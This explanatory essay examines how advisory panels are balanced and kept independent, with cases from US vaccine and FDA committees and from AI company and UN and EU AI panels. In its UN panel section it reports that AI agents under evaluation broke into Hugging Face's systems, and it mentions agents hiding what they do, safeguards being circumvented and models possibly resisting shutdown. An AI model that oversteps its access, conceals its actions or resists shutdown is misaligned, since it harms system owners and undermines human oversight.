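The medical groups also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. Murphy did not base the decision on that argument and left aside a related claim of undue influence, so the ruling doesn't settle how many vaccine sceptics a balanced committee may contain. The court would have had to answer that question if Kennedy had appointed fifteen experienced vaccine researchers who all doubted the childhood schedule.

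### The appeal

The government appealed only against the stay of the appointments. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), its lawyers argued that nobody can challenge an appointment to an advisory committee in this way, because the appointment has no legal effect until the CDC director adopts a recommendation from the committee. They accused Murphy of "judicial credentialing", or checking members' qualifications one by one without first saying what standard FACA sets.

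The complaint about the standard is partly justified, because FACA doesn't define fair balance and the same appeals court had said in 2020 that an agency could balance a committee in many different ways. But if no court could review appointments, an agency could ignore the requirement. The medical groups would have to wait for each bad recommendation and challenge that instead.

The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. The government asked Murphy to suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. Murphy refused, because choosing whom to remove would amount to selecting the committee by veto, and the department's failure to follow its process had tainted all the appointments. The stay therefore covered four people whom the judge had not found unqualified and left the committee with two members and no quorum.

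At the hearing on 6 October 2026, some of the three appeal judges seemed troubled by this. The chief judge, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law authorised or justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). If the appeals court overturns the stay for that reason, it may never need to decide what fair balance means.

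The appeal was apparently still undecided on 10 November, when IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) reported that the health department was accepting nominations for new members until the end of the year. The committee has not met since the ruling. The FDA has approved a new flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the CDC's vaccine recommendations have stalled. Murphy did not forbid Kennedy to appoint other people, but the government's lawyer told the appeals court that the committee wasn't meeting because of concern that a court could block new appointments too.

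### Rewriting the test

While the case was under way, the government changed the rules Murphy used to judge it. From 16 December 2025, the General Services Administration, which oversees federal advisory committees, no longer required agencies to write a membership balance plan when they set up or renewed a committee. These plans had to state what expertise and viewpoints the committee needed and how the agency would find them. ACIP still had a plan, and Murphy used it as evidence of what the department had thought a balanced committee would look like. Without a plan, courts and the public have less to compare a committee's actual members with.

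Agencies sometimes still have to describe their selection criteria. When the CDC re-established the committee in May 2026, its *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP); Notice of Charter Re-Establishment* (2026) listed twelve areas in which the agency wanted balanced expertise, from immunology and biostatistics to consumer and community perspectives. But the notice gives no numbers for any of them, and it says only that the search "may include" a public call for nominations.

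The charter has also changed. A version issued in April, a few weeks after the ruling, added knowledge of "recovery from serious vaccine injuries" to the qualifications, according to HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026). It also introduced balance by geography and speciality, as pharmaphorum's *Kennedy changes vaccine panel charter after legal setback* reports. The department withdrew that charter in May because of its own mistake over the notice period. In June it issued another that no longer required vaccine expertise, only that the members together cover a balanced range of relevant fields. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* quotes the medical groups' lawyer, who called the new charter an attempt to make things look better on paper. The department said the new charter clarified the committee's role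 and would improve transparency and efficiency.

Judging the members as a group is reasonable. A health economist who has never worked on vaccines could help the committee a good deal, provided that enough other members can assess a vaccine trial. But the June wording doesn't say how many is enough. Because Murphy measured the members against the charter, a looser charter will make the next unbalanced committee harder to challenge.

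### False balance

A panel can also be misleading because it is too even. Suppose 95% of the specialists in a field accept a conclusion and 5% reject it. If an agency picked 15 of them at random, the chance of getting no dissenter at all would be

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%

An agency that wanted the minority view on its panel would often have to seek out someone who holds it. But giving each side about half the seats on a 15-member panel would turn a 19-to-1 majority among specialists into an 8-to-7 majority. One absence or one switched vote could then change the panel's advice, and anyone watching the meeting would think the question was unsettled.

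Researchers first studied this problem, known as false balance, mainly in journalism. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that it was entirely natural, although climate scientists had largely accepted the first.

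Giving people the true numbers may not be enough to correct the impression. In experiments that the psychologist Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how a panel of economists had split on several questions. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side distinguished less sharply between questions on which economists nearly all agreed and questions on which they were divided, even with the counts in front of them. Committee members have more time and usually know more than Koehler's participants did, but the lay members and the public may be just as susceptible.

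### Dissenters who turn out to be right

The argument for including dissenters is that a majority of experts is sometimes wrong. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors, proposed that a bacterium caused many stomach ulcers. Most specialists blamed acid and stress, and took about a decade to change their minds. A committee on ulcer drugs that reflected expert opinion in 1984 would probably have included neither of them. Some British ecologists say the government also didn't listen to them in 1986, when they warned that caesium would stay mobile in Cumbrian peat.

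Stories about dissenters who proved right are easy to overuse. Disagreeing with the majority is not evidence that someone is right. People remember the dissenters who won a Nobel Prize, as Marshall and Warren did in 2005, and forget the many more whose theories failed.

The dissenters in both stories were also qualified. Warren was a pathologist who had seen the bacteria in stomach samples, Marshall was treating patients, and the ecologists knew about soil. A committee that required relevant expertise could have appointed any of them. Requiring expertise doesn't have to exclude unpopular views, and the best-known cases of wrongly ignored dissent give little support for appointing people who lack expertise.

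A competence requirement can exclude dissenting views if the specialists who apply it treat agreement as a sign of competence. This is the best argument against leaving balance to the experts. Every field decides who belongs to it, and a panel of astrologers chosen by astrologers would agree that astrology works. A partial remedy is to write the criteria before looking at candidates' conclusions, and to base them on what candidates have done. "Has analysed safety data from a large vaccine trial" doesn't favour either side, but "accepts the established evidence on vaccine safety" does. Scoring candidates on questions with known answers could serve the same purpose.

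Even a dissenter who is wrong may improve the discussion. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups with one member who really disagreed produced more original ideas than groups with someone playing devil's advocate. These were short laboratory exercises, so they are weak evidence about a committee that meets for years. Still, they suggest that an agency can't get the full benefit of a critic by asking a loyal member to argue the other side.

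How many seats dissenters get matters as much as whether they get any. A single qualified critic on a panel of 15 can make the majority explain itself and can put a minority opinion on record, but can't decide a vote. Eight critics would be a majority, so an agency that appoints eight needs a reason beyond hearing the other side. Someone with an unusual theory and no relevant experience can still speak as a witness, without getting a vote on the evidence.

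Dissent about values is different, because expertise in vaccines doesn't qualify anyone to say how much protection is worth a rare injury. A parent whose child had a serious reaction to a vaccine can tell the committee what living with that injury involves, which helps it judge how severe the injury is. The qualification in the April charter was defensible to that extent. But the parent's experience can't show how often the injury happens. A committee that gives that parent a seat should also hear from a parent whose unvaccinated child caught measles, since both families live with the consequences of its advice.

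### Google's ethics council

FACA doesn't cover a company's own advisers, so an AI developer can balance a panel however it likes. Google tried to balance one in March 2019, when it announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a former diplomat, several technical researchers and the head of a drone company.

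The eighth member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her statements and record on transgender people, gay rights and immigration. Supporters of the appointment said the council needed a range of political opinion. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, had already withdrawn. Luciano Floridi, the philosopher, stayed on but publicly called the choice of James a grave error. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

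Both sides could have appealed to balance. Millions of Americans shared James's politics and used Google's products, so there was a case for having a conservative on the council. But facial recognition can misclassify transgender people, and the petitioners thought it wrong to seat someone who opposed legal protections for a group that the technology might harm. Testing James's knowledge of machine learning would not have resolved this, because the disagreement was about values and about whether some views should disqualify a person from an ethics council.

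Google made the dispute harder to settle by announcing names without publicly explaining how it had chosen them. If it had first published the viewpoints it wanted and invited nominations for each, the employees could have argued about those viewpoints before anyone's reputation was at stake. They might have objected just as strongly, but Google would have had other candidates to consider, including conservatives with a background in technology policy and people from the groups most exposed to facial recognition errors.

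### Balance among people who disagree about AI

Vaccine specialists broadly agree that the benefits of the main childhood vaccines far outweigh the risks, so a panel split evenly on that question would misrepresent their views. Field's survey showed that AI researchers have no comparable agreement about which risks are serious. An agency therefore could not justify leaving out either the worried or the unworried by saying it was avoiding false balance.

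A panel also cannot copy the proportions of opinion in the field, because nobody knows them. Estimates change with the wording of the question and with who counts as an AI expert. Murphy could consult a charter that listed the relevant kinds of expertise and was backed by decades of practice. A new AI committee has no such history. If its charter defined expertise as building large models, it would exclude many people who study how those models cause harm. If the charter required publications on catastrophic risk, the committee would mostly attract people who already took that risk seriously.

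It helps to consider balance separately for each question. Some questions about AI have clear answers, such as whether determined users can sometimes get around a chatbot's safeguards. Testers have done so many times, and a panel doesn't need a member who denies it. It is much less certain how likely a future system is to resist being switched off. On that question, the panel should include at least one competent person from each serious camp. It should also publish their reasons as well as any vote, because a 6 to 3 split may reveal more about whom the agency invited than about the risk.

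A panel balanced between people who are worried about AI and people who aren't can still have large gaps. Someone who studies discrimination by hiring software and someone who studies AI-assisted bioweapons may both think AI is dangerous, but they would ask a developer for different tests. A panel might have four members on each side of the argument about catastrophe and nobody who has examined a hiring system. That panel would fail FACA's test of functions if its job included hiring software.

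## Independence from industry and from the appointing body

A panel with competent members and a fair balance of views can still give bad advice if its members profit from a particular answer or depend on whoever appointed them. Suppose a regulator asks a nurse whether an infusion pump is safe enough. The nurse may own shares in the manufacturer, or may know that the regulator wants to approve the pump and drops advisers who cause trouble. Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the shares but do little about pressure from the regulator, because a nurse under that pressure may have no money at stake in the pump.

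### Interests, opinions and appointments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, distinguishes interests from opinions. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) says people have a conflict if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. Someone who holds a strong view but wouldn't profit from it is at most biased, which the IPCC handles by choosing other people to balance that bias. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, from a US study of FDA committees, likewise treats "intellectual bias" separately from financial interests.

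By this test, a researcher who thinks frontier models are dangerous has no conflict of interest. The case is less clear if the researcher's institute raises more money when people are frightened, since that gain is real but indirect.

Dependence on the appointing body is a separate problem. An adviser may want another term, or may have seen the authority dismiss a whole committee, as Kennedy did with the vaccine advisers. The usual protections are fixed terms, published selection criteria, and freedom to choose questions and publish the answers, none of which would appear on an adviser's financial disclosure form.

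### Disclosure, recusal, waiver and exclusion

American law generally bars federal advisory committee members from taking part in meetings that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child. In *More Transparency Needed on Policies for Making Conflict of Interest Determinations* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined how the FDA applies this law.

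The first step is disclosure. Before each meeting, members list their relevant shares, jobs, consulting work and grants on a confidential form, along with any relationships that might make them look partial. Committees lose almost no expertise by requiring this, but disclosure alone doesn't remove bias. The FDA also relies on members to report honestly. Officials told GAO that they don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

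A member with a conflict of interest can be recused from a meeting and stay on the committee. The committee then loses the member's advice on the subject they know best. For example, a doctor who helped run a drug's trials has to stay away when the committee discusses that drug.

The FDA can instead grant a waiver if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It must publish the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. If a member has no financial conflict but might look partial, for instance because of a close friendship with someone at the company, the FDA can give a similar authorisation. It granted 123 of these between the 2018 and 2024 fiscal years and did not publish them, because federal ethics rules generally keep that information confidential.

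Exclusion bars a whole class of people, such as company employees, from serving. It is the easiest rule for outsiders to check, but it also excludes the most expertise, because companies tend to hire and consult the same people a regulator would want.

A conflict of interest can work against the company under review. In January 2025 an FDA committee discussed an injection for leg pain caused by a slipped disc. One member owned shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms, so might have gained if the FDA had rejected the injection. The agency granted a waiver that let the member take part, partly because the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments, excluding property.

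### Financial ties and votes

The best-known evidence on whether such ties affect votes comes from *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), by the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter. She compared the votes and declared interests of 1,379 members of the FDA's drug committees. The data covered 15 years and almost 16,000 votes, according to The Milbank Quarterly, which published the study.

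Members with no financial ties had about a 52% chance of voting for the company whose drug was under review. The chance was about 63% for members with ties only to that company, and about 84% for those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Members with ties both to the company and to its competitors showed no such bias.

The last group's interests may cancel out, since a decision that helps one client may hurt another. An expert whom many companies want to hire may also risk little by annoying one of them. Or companies may recruit advisers who already think well of a drug, in which case that opinion would explain both the tie and the vote. The study could not assign ties at random, so it can't fully separate these explanations. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that if regulators simply count ties, "we will lose some good along with the bad".

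An eleven-point difference in one member's vote seldom changes a committee's recommendation. Suppose a committee has 13 members, and 12 of them each have an independent 52% chance of voting yes. They will split 6 to 6 about 22% of the time, and only then does the thirteenth vote decide the matter. If the thirteenth member has ties only to the company, the chance of a favourable majority rises by

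0.22 × (63 − 52) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

A member of the company's advisory board would add about 7 points. Real members hear the same evidence and tend to vote together, so close votes are probably rarer and the effect smaller than estimated here.

Other studies also found little effect on outcomes. Peter Lurie, then at the consumer group Public Citizen, led an analysis of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to the Pink Sheet, the analysis found only a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and votes, and concluded that removing the conflicted members would not have changed the results. The group still recommended recusing members with large conflicts. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a later paper that also found little practical effect.

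How conflicts of interest relate to advisers' votes depends on how a conflict is defined. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while members with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to. A member's expertise and other characteristics predicted votes better than either measure.

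These studies count votes, so they miss what a conflicted member says to persuade the others. They also mostly cover a period with looser rules. Congress capped waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012, but fewer than 4% of participants received one in each year from 2015 to 2024. With so few conflicts, it is hard to tell whether today's rules are about right or too strict.

### How the FDA judges a conflict

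GAO compared the two committees that review opioid painkillers with the FDA's other drug committees. The figures for the opioid committees run from June 2018 to May 2025, and those for the others run to September 2024.

| Meetings about | Number of meetings | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids and other pain treatments | 17 | 496 | 15 (3.0%) | 1 (0.2%) |
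| Cancer drugs | 26 | 673 | 57 (8.5%) | 24 (3.6%) |
| Other drug topics | 81 | 1,893 | 66 (3.5%) | 27 (1.4%) |

Cancer specialists may do more paid work for drug companies, which would make conflicts harder to avoid on a cancer drug committee. But nobody outside the FDA can tell whether 57 recusals was too many or too few, because the agency doesn't publish how it decides. Its 2008 guidance set out a ten-step procedure, but the FDA withdrew it in 2019 to update it. A 2012 law requires new guidance, and officials said in July 2025 that they had written a draft. The FDA had still not published one by March 2026.

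GAO recommended that the FDA set a timetable for the guidance and publish its current method in the meantime. It also recommended that the agency explain how it judges guest speakers, whom it can let speak despite a conflict without a formal waiver. The health department agreed with all three recommendations.

Members of the public who speak at the hearings have even fewer obligations. The FDA only encourages them to disclose their interests, and speakers did so in 109 of 137 presentations at the opioid committees' meetings, mostly to say that they had no relevant ones. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that when an FDA committee considered a drug for low sexual desire in women, many speakers who favoured approval had received money from its maker, Sprout, or belonged to a coalition campaigning for the drug.

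### Fewer employees, more hand-picked experts

In April 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced that employees of companies the agency regulates would no longer serve as official committee members where the law allowed the agency to exclude them. Makary said that having them there "represents a cozy relationship" and that public trust was at an all-time low. The FDA also promised to strengthen the role of patients and carers.

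The change left some industry influence in place. The law still requires a non-voting industry representative on drug committees. Industry employees could still attend and present their views, and the FDA could make rare exceptions for expertise available nowhere else. Kanter and Mankowitz found that patients and carers can have industry ties too.

In 2025 the FDA convened five "expert panels" while holding far fewer committee meetings, which its drug chief called redundant. Unlike committee members, the panelists gave short individual presentations, did not answer set questions and made no collective recommendation. The FDA did not screen them for conflicts of interest beforehand, according to *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026).

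In July 2025, one panel discussed the prominent warnings on hormone treatments for the menopause. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to remove them, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. Because the panel was chosen for its views, it can't give the public much reason to think the decision was right. The decision may still have been right, as many menopause specialists had long thought the warnings too broad.

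C. Joseph Ross Daval and Aaron Kesselheim, who both worked on the study of committee votes, argued that the FDA's panels were probably unlawful. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the source of the fair-balance rule, also requires public notice, open meetings and published documents. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the Act applies only when an agency seeks advice from a group as a whole, and not from "a collection of individuals". The FDA says on its website that individual panellists may offer recommendations. Daval and Kesselheim think the agency chose that wording to avoid the Act while still benefiting from the authority of a real committee.

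FDA officials told GAO that the panels are different from advisory committees and that the Act doesn't cover them. The 1993 ruling partly supports this, since the panellists never deliberated or voted. The main evidence against the FDA is that Makary used the panel as the basis for a decision, though a court might still find that he had relied on several individuals who happened to agree.

Kanter, who was not involved in the article, told Craven that people who follow the FDA generally thought the panels were unlawful. He added that probably nobody had enough to gain from suing. Even a successful suit might only force the FDA to screen panellists and publish documents, and the agency could then keep choosing people who already agreed with it. Daval and Kesselheim object more broadly that the FDA was "soliciting advice after it has decided what to do".

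By July 2026 Makary had left, and the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, had decided to restore the routine use of advisory committees. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) reported that seven members of a committee due to discuss peptides had ties to peptide businesses. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that some pharmacies prepare to order and clinics sell as treatments. The FDA had not yet disclosed who would sit on another committee, which was to consider RP1, an experimental melanoma treatment.

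Some ties are hard to avoid on the peptide committee, because it advises on substances that pharmacies prepare and needs members who know that trade. It already had the highest waiver rate among the drug committees GAO counted, with five waivers for 82 invitations. But seven members with ties could easily swing a vote, so they are a much more serious problem than one conflicted member among thirteen. It would also help to know which of the seven would gain from a favourable vote, and by how much.

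### OpenAI's well-being council

No advisory committee law covers the advisers that AI companies appoint, so a company can choose its critics, decide what to show them and keep their advice secret. OpenAI set up an eight-member council on well-being in October 2025. Its members, nearly all of them non-technical advisers, included psychologists who study digital treatment for depression and young people's use of media, a computer scientist who studies mental health online, and a former paediatrician who had run a health foundation.

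OpenAI's council on well-being and AI could only advise. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the company wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". It had already consulted some members informally, and credited them with helping to decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents.

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, its members unanimously objected, the Wall Street Journal reported in March. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to access the erotica. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide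 coach". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, OpenAI had already told the council that it planned to go ahead.

Some technical evidence supported the concern about children. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one point misclassified about 12% of under-age users as adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that could mean up to 12 million children misclassified. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's reply that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

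In early March OpenAI postponed the launch without setting a new date. It said it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It still intended to release the feature, so as of March 2026 it was unclear whether the council's objection would prevail. The objection may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI's own staff had raised similar concerns, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

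OpenAI had picked every member of the council, and all of them still opposed the erotica plan that Altman had publicly backed, so advisers appointed by a company aren't always compliant. The council's main weakness was that OpenAI could ignore its advice without telling the public. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published a month after the briefing, mentions working with the council on a feature that alerts a trusted contact when a user may need support. It does not mention the council's objection to erotica, which the public learned about from a newspaper.

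### The resignations at Axon

Members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, publicly disagreed with the company. Axon set up the board in 2018 with experts on policing, civil liberties and technology. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for Taser drones that could be stationed in schools.

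Nine members resigned in June, objecting to the idea itself and to Axon's decision to announce it after the board had advised against a much smaller proposal. Axon paused the project at about the same time. As with OpenAI, the advisers' effect is hard to isolate because the announcement had also drawn wide public criticism.

Resigning gave the Axon members some power because it showed customers and reporters that people who knew the plan well thought it was wrong. OpenAI's council did not use this power on the issue of erotica, at least publicly. But members can only resign once, and the company can then find replacements who are easier to work with. Axon later set up a new advisory council.

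The board's earlier advice had also worked for a while. In 2019 it recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. But the advice depended on the company's goodwill, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against a watch list.

### The UN panel and its funders

An adviser to governments may still work for an AI company, even though they can seem more independent than one appointed by a company. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses research for governments but sets no rules. Its 40 members serve for three years. The General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, and to keep doing so if appointed. It doesn't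 require members to recuse themselves, and it bars UN employees from the panel but not employees of AI companies.

Four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They include Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, both listed as members in AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026). Governments had broadly agreed during the negotiations that the panel should be independent of such companies.

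In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September. The panel concluded that OpenAI's immediate failure was overlooking basic cybersecurity. More seriously, it warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

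Four days later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest and that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Acknowledging conflicts is not the same as admitting that they changed the panel's findings. The General Assembly required members to disclose conflicts because it expected them to have some.

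One public example of such a tie involves the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. One of LawZero's first donors was Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. This isn't a conflict of interest by the IPCC's definition, because Bengio would not directly profit if Anthropic did well. It also isn't obvious which way such a tie would push anyone. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might enjoy criticism of OpenAI, while one who cares about AI safety might welcome a frightening report about any company. The brief's harsh tone therefore doesn't prove that the panel was free of influence.

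The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This gives the panel more protection from governments than the IPCC has, because governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. The United Nations' *FAQ* offers members' disclosures as the main safeguard against outside interests, but readers can't use those disclosures to judge members' independence without seeing them.

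In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the UN Scientific Panel on AI for disclosing too little about its funding and its members' interests (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The panel's first report named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of interests from individual members. Tucker and colleagues said they did not doubt the members' integrity. They wanted published declarations, a standing committee with power to recuse members, and pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular report. The European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

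They also noted that the report concentrated on frontier models and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's most prominent members study in their own research. Those research interests may have influenced the report's focus in a way that no disclosure form would reveal. The focus may also reflect a sound judgement about what matters most, but the panel had not explained how it chose its priorities.

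The appointments were also disputed. After three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the UN Secretary-General chose 40 and the General Assembly appointed them. The Inquirer reports that an American delegate complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict involving an expert Russia had nominated. Fixed three-year terms should help protect the members' independence, because a government can't easily remove someone mid-term for writing a finding it dislikes.

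An adviser's ties can also build up across several bodies. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, points out that Bengio chaired an AI safety report for the British government and joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project Bengio leads. Each role may be properly run, but Kahl complains that nobody has shown that anyone checks the roles in combination.

### How strict a rule AI can bear

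The Irish Council for Civil Liberties favours a strict rule. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, its paper on the European Union's AI experts, argues that AI companies have funded so many think tanks and academics that the European Commission could not manage the conflicts of interest case by case. The EU did bar current employees and contractors of AI companies from the panel.

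The same funding also makes a very strict rule hard to satisfy. A regulator that rejected everyone with any link to AI money would lose many academics and most of the organisations that test AI models. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises a forum of twelve such organisations for asking AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of the twelve share funders and people, and the head of one used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some of their donors' money comes from AI. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that future grants from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, depend on AI companies' stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident.

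Pham-Kanter's results might seem to offer a way out, since a regulator could prefer experts with ties to several AI companies. That works only when the panel is judging one company's product. Suppose an adviser owns $30,000 of shares in each of two rival developers. If approving one company's model would raise its shares by 10% and lower its rival's by 10%, the adviser gains

$3,000 − $3,000 = $0

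But if the panel is considering a safety rule that would cost both companies 10% of their value, the adviser stands to lose

$3,000 + $3,000 = $6,000

Advisers' ties cancel out in the first kind of decision but add up in the second, which includes much of the advice governments want about AI.

AI developers' employees could be excluded from a vote and still share what they know as witnesses, as drug companies' scientists do at FDA meetings. This works only if the regulator can compel the company to answer questions. The FAA's specialists were independent enough of Boeing, but they never saw the full description of MCAS. A regulator that can't demand test results and incident records will be tempted to appoint insiders to learn what the company is doing, and will then have to trust them to disclose what their employer would prefer to hide.

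How strict the rules are could depend on an adviser's tie to industry. Current employees and shareholders of a company should not vote on its models, and people with shares in any large AI developer should sell them before voting on rules for the whole industry. Advisers who used to work for a company or received a research grant from it may only need to disclose this publicly and, if the tie is recent, recuse themselves from decisions about that company. Excluding everyone who has ever worked at a developer would rule out most of the people who have seen how these companies make safety decisions.

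A strict rule against financial ties to AI companies is much easier to apply to non-technical advisers than to technical ones. Psychologists learn about teenagers by working with them, and nurses learn about alarms on the ward, so neither needs shares in an AI company or a consulting contract with one. There are also many more psychologists and nurses than people who have trained a frontier model. A regulator that can't find a child psychologist without a conflict of interest probably hasn't looked very hard, whereas the shortage of unconflicted experts on model training can be a real problem.

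Such a rule still doesn't settle who appoints the advisers. A company could let an outside body, such as a professional association, nominate them. It could also give them fixed terms and let them publish their advice without its permission. OpenAI's council might have given the same warning under those conditions, but parents could have read it in January.

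## Choosing advisers for two AI decisions

Since 2025, governments have set up several bodies to advise them on AI. For most of these, they look first for people with a reputation in AI research or policy, then adjust for nationality, gender or ties to industry. A regulator with a specific decision to make could instead list what it needs to know and look for people who know it.

### Two bodies in the European Union

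The EU's Scientific Panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the criteria for membership. Members need up-to-date scientific, technical or "sociotechnical" expertise on AI or its effects, which can include knowledge of fundamental rights or of a sector that uses AI. They can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel has at most 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of those countries.

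The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required more of candidates. They needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. Most are technical, such as measuring the computing power used in training, but one covers misuse and includes public health, discrimination and the manipulation of populations. A psychiatrist who had published on chatbots could qualify, but a crisis-line worker who had spoken to hundreds of suicidal callers probably couldn't.

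Most of the 60 members work in universities, according to the European Commission. Computer scientists and AI safety researchers predominate, but the members also include the law professors Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard, the philosopher Judith Simon, the economist Jakub Growiec, and Jassi Pannu, a doctor who works on biosecurity. Five members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are current or former members of the same research centre at the University of Cambridge, so their views may not be fully independent.

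On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and how well people can monitor models. Monitoring depends partly on the people doing it, but none of the eight areas in the call mentions human factors.

Companies and campaigners belong to a separate body, the Advisory Forum, along with more academics. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit with a member on the Forum, counts only 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. Forum members are unpaid, whereas Scientific Panel members receive a fee for tasks the AI Office gives them. The lack of pay makes it harder for a small charity than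 for a large company to spare someone.

The two bodies also have different powers. The Scientific Panel can vote by majority to send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The panellist leading a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from the model's developer if a third of the members support the request. The Forum gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the board of national authorities asks for them.

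The EU has good reason to keep AI companies away from a competitor's confidential documents and from votes on whether its model is dangerous. But it has separated people by expertise as well as by independence, so a mental health charity that takes no industry money sits on the Forum with the companies. If a developer's files showed how often its chatbot misses a suicidal message, the Scientific Panel could obtain that figure, but the people who know what a user is likely to do next may be on the Forum, which can't see it. The panel can hold hearings with outsiders if at least three members ask and the chair agrees, but those outsiders would be witnesses and still wouldn't see the files.

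### The UN, California and Britain

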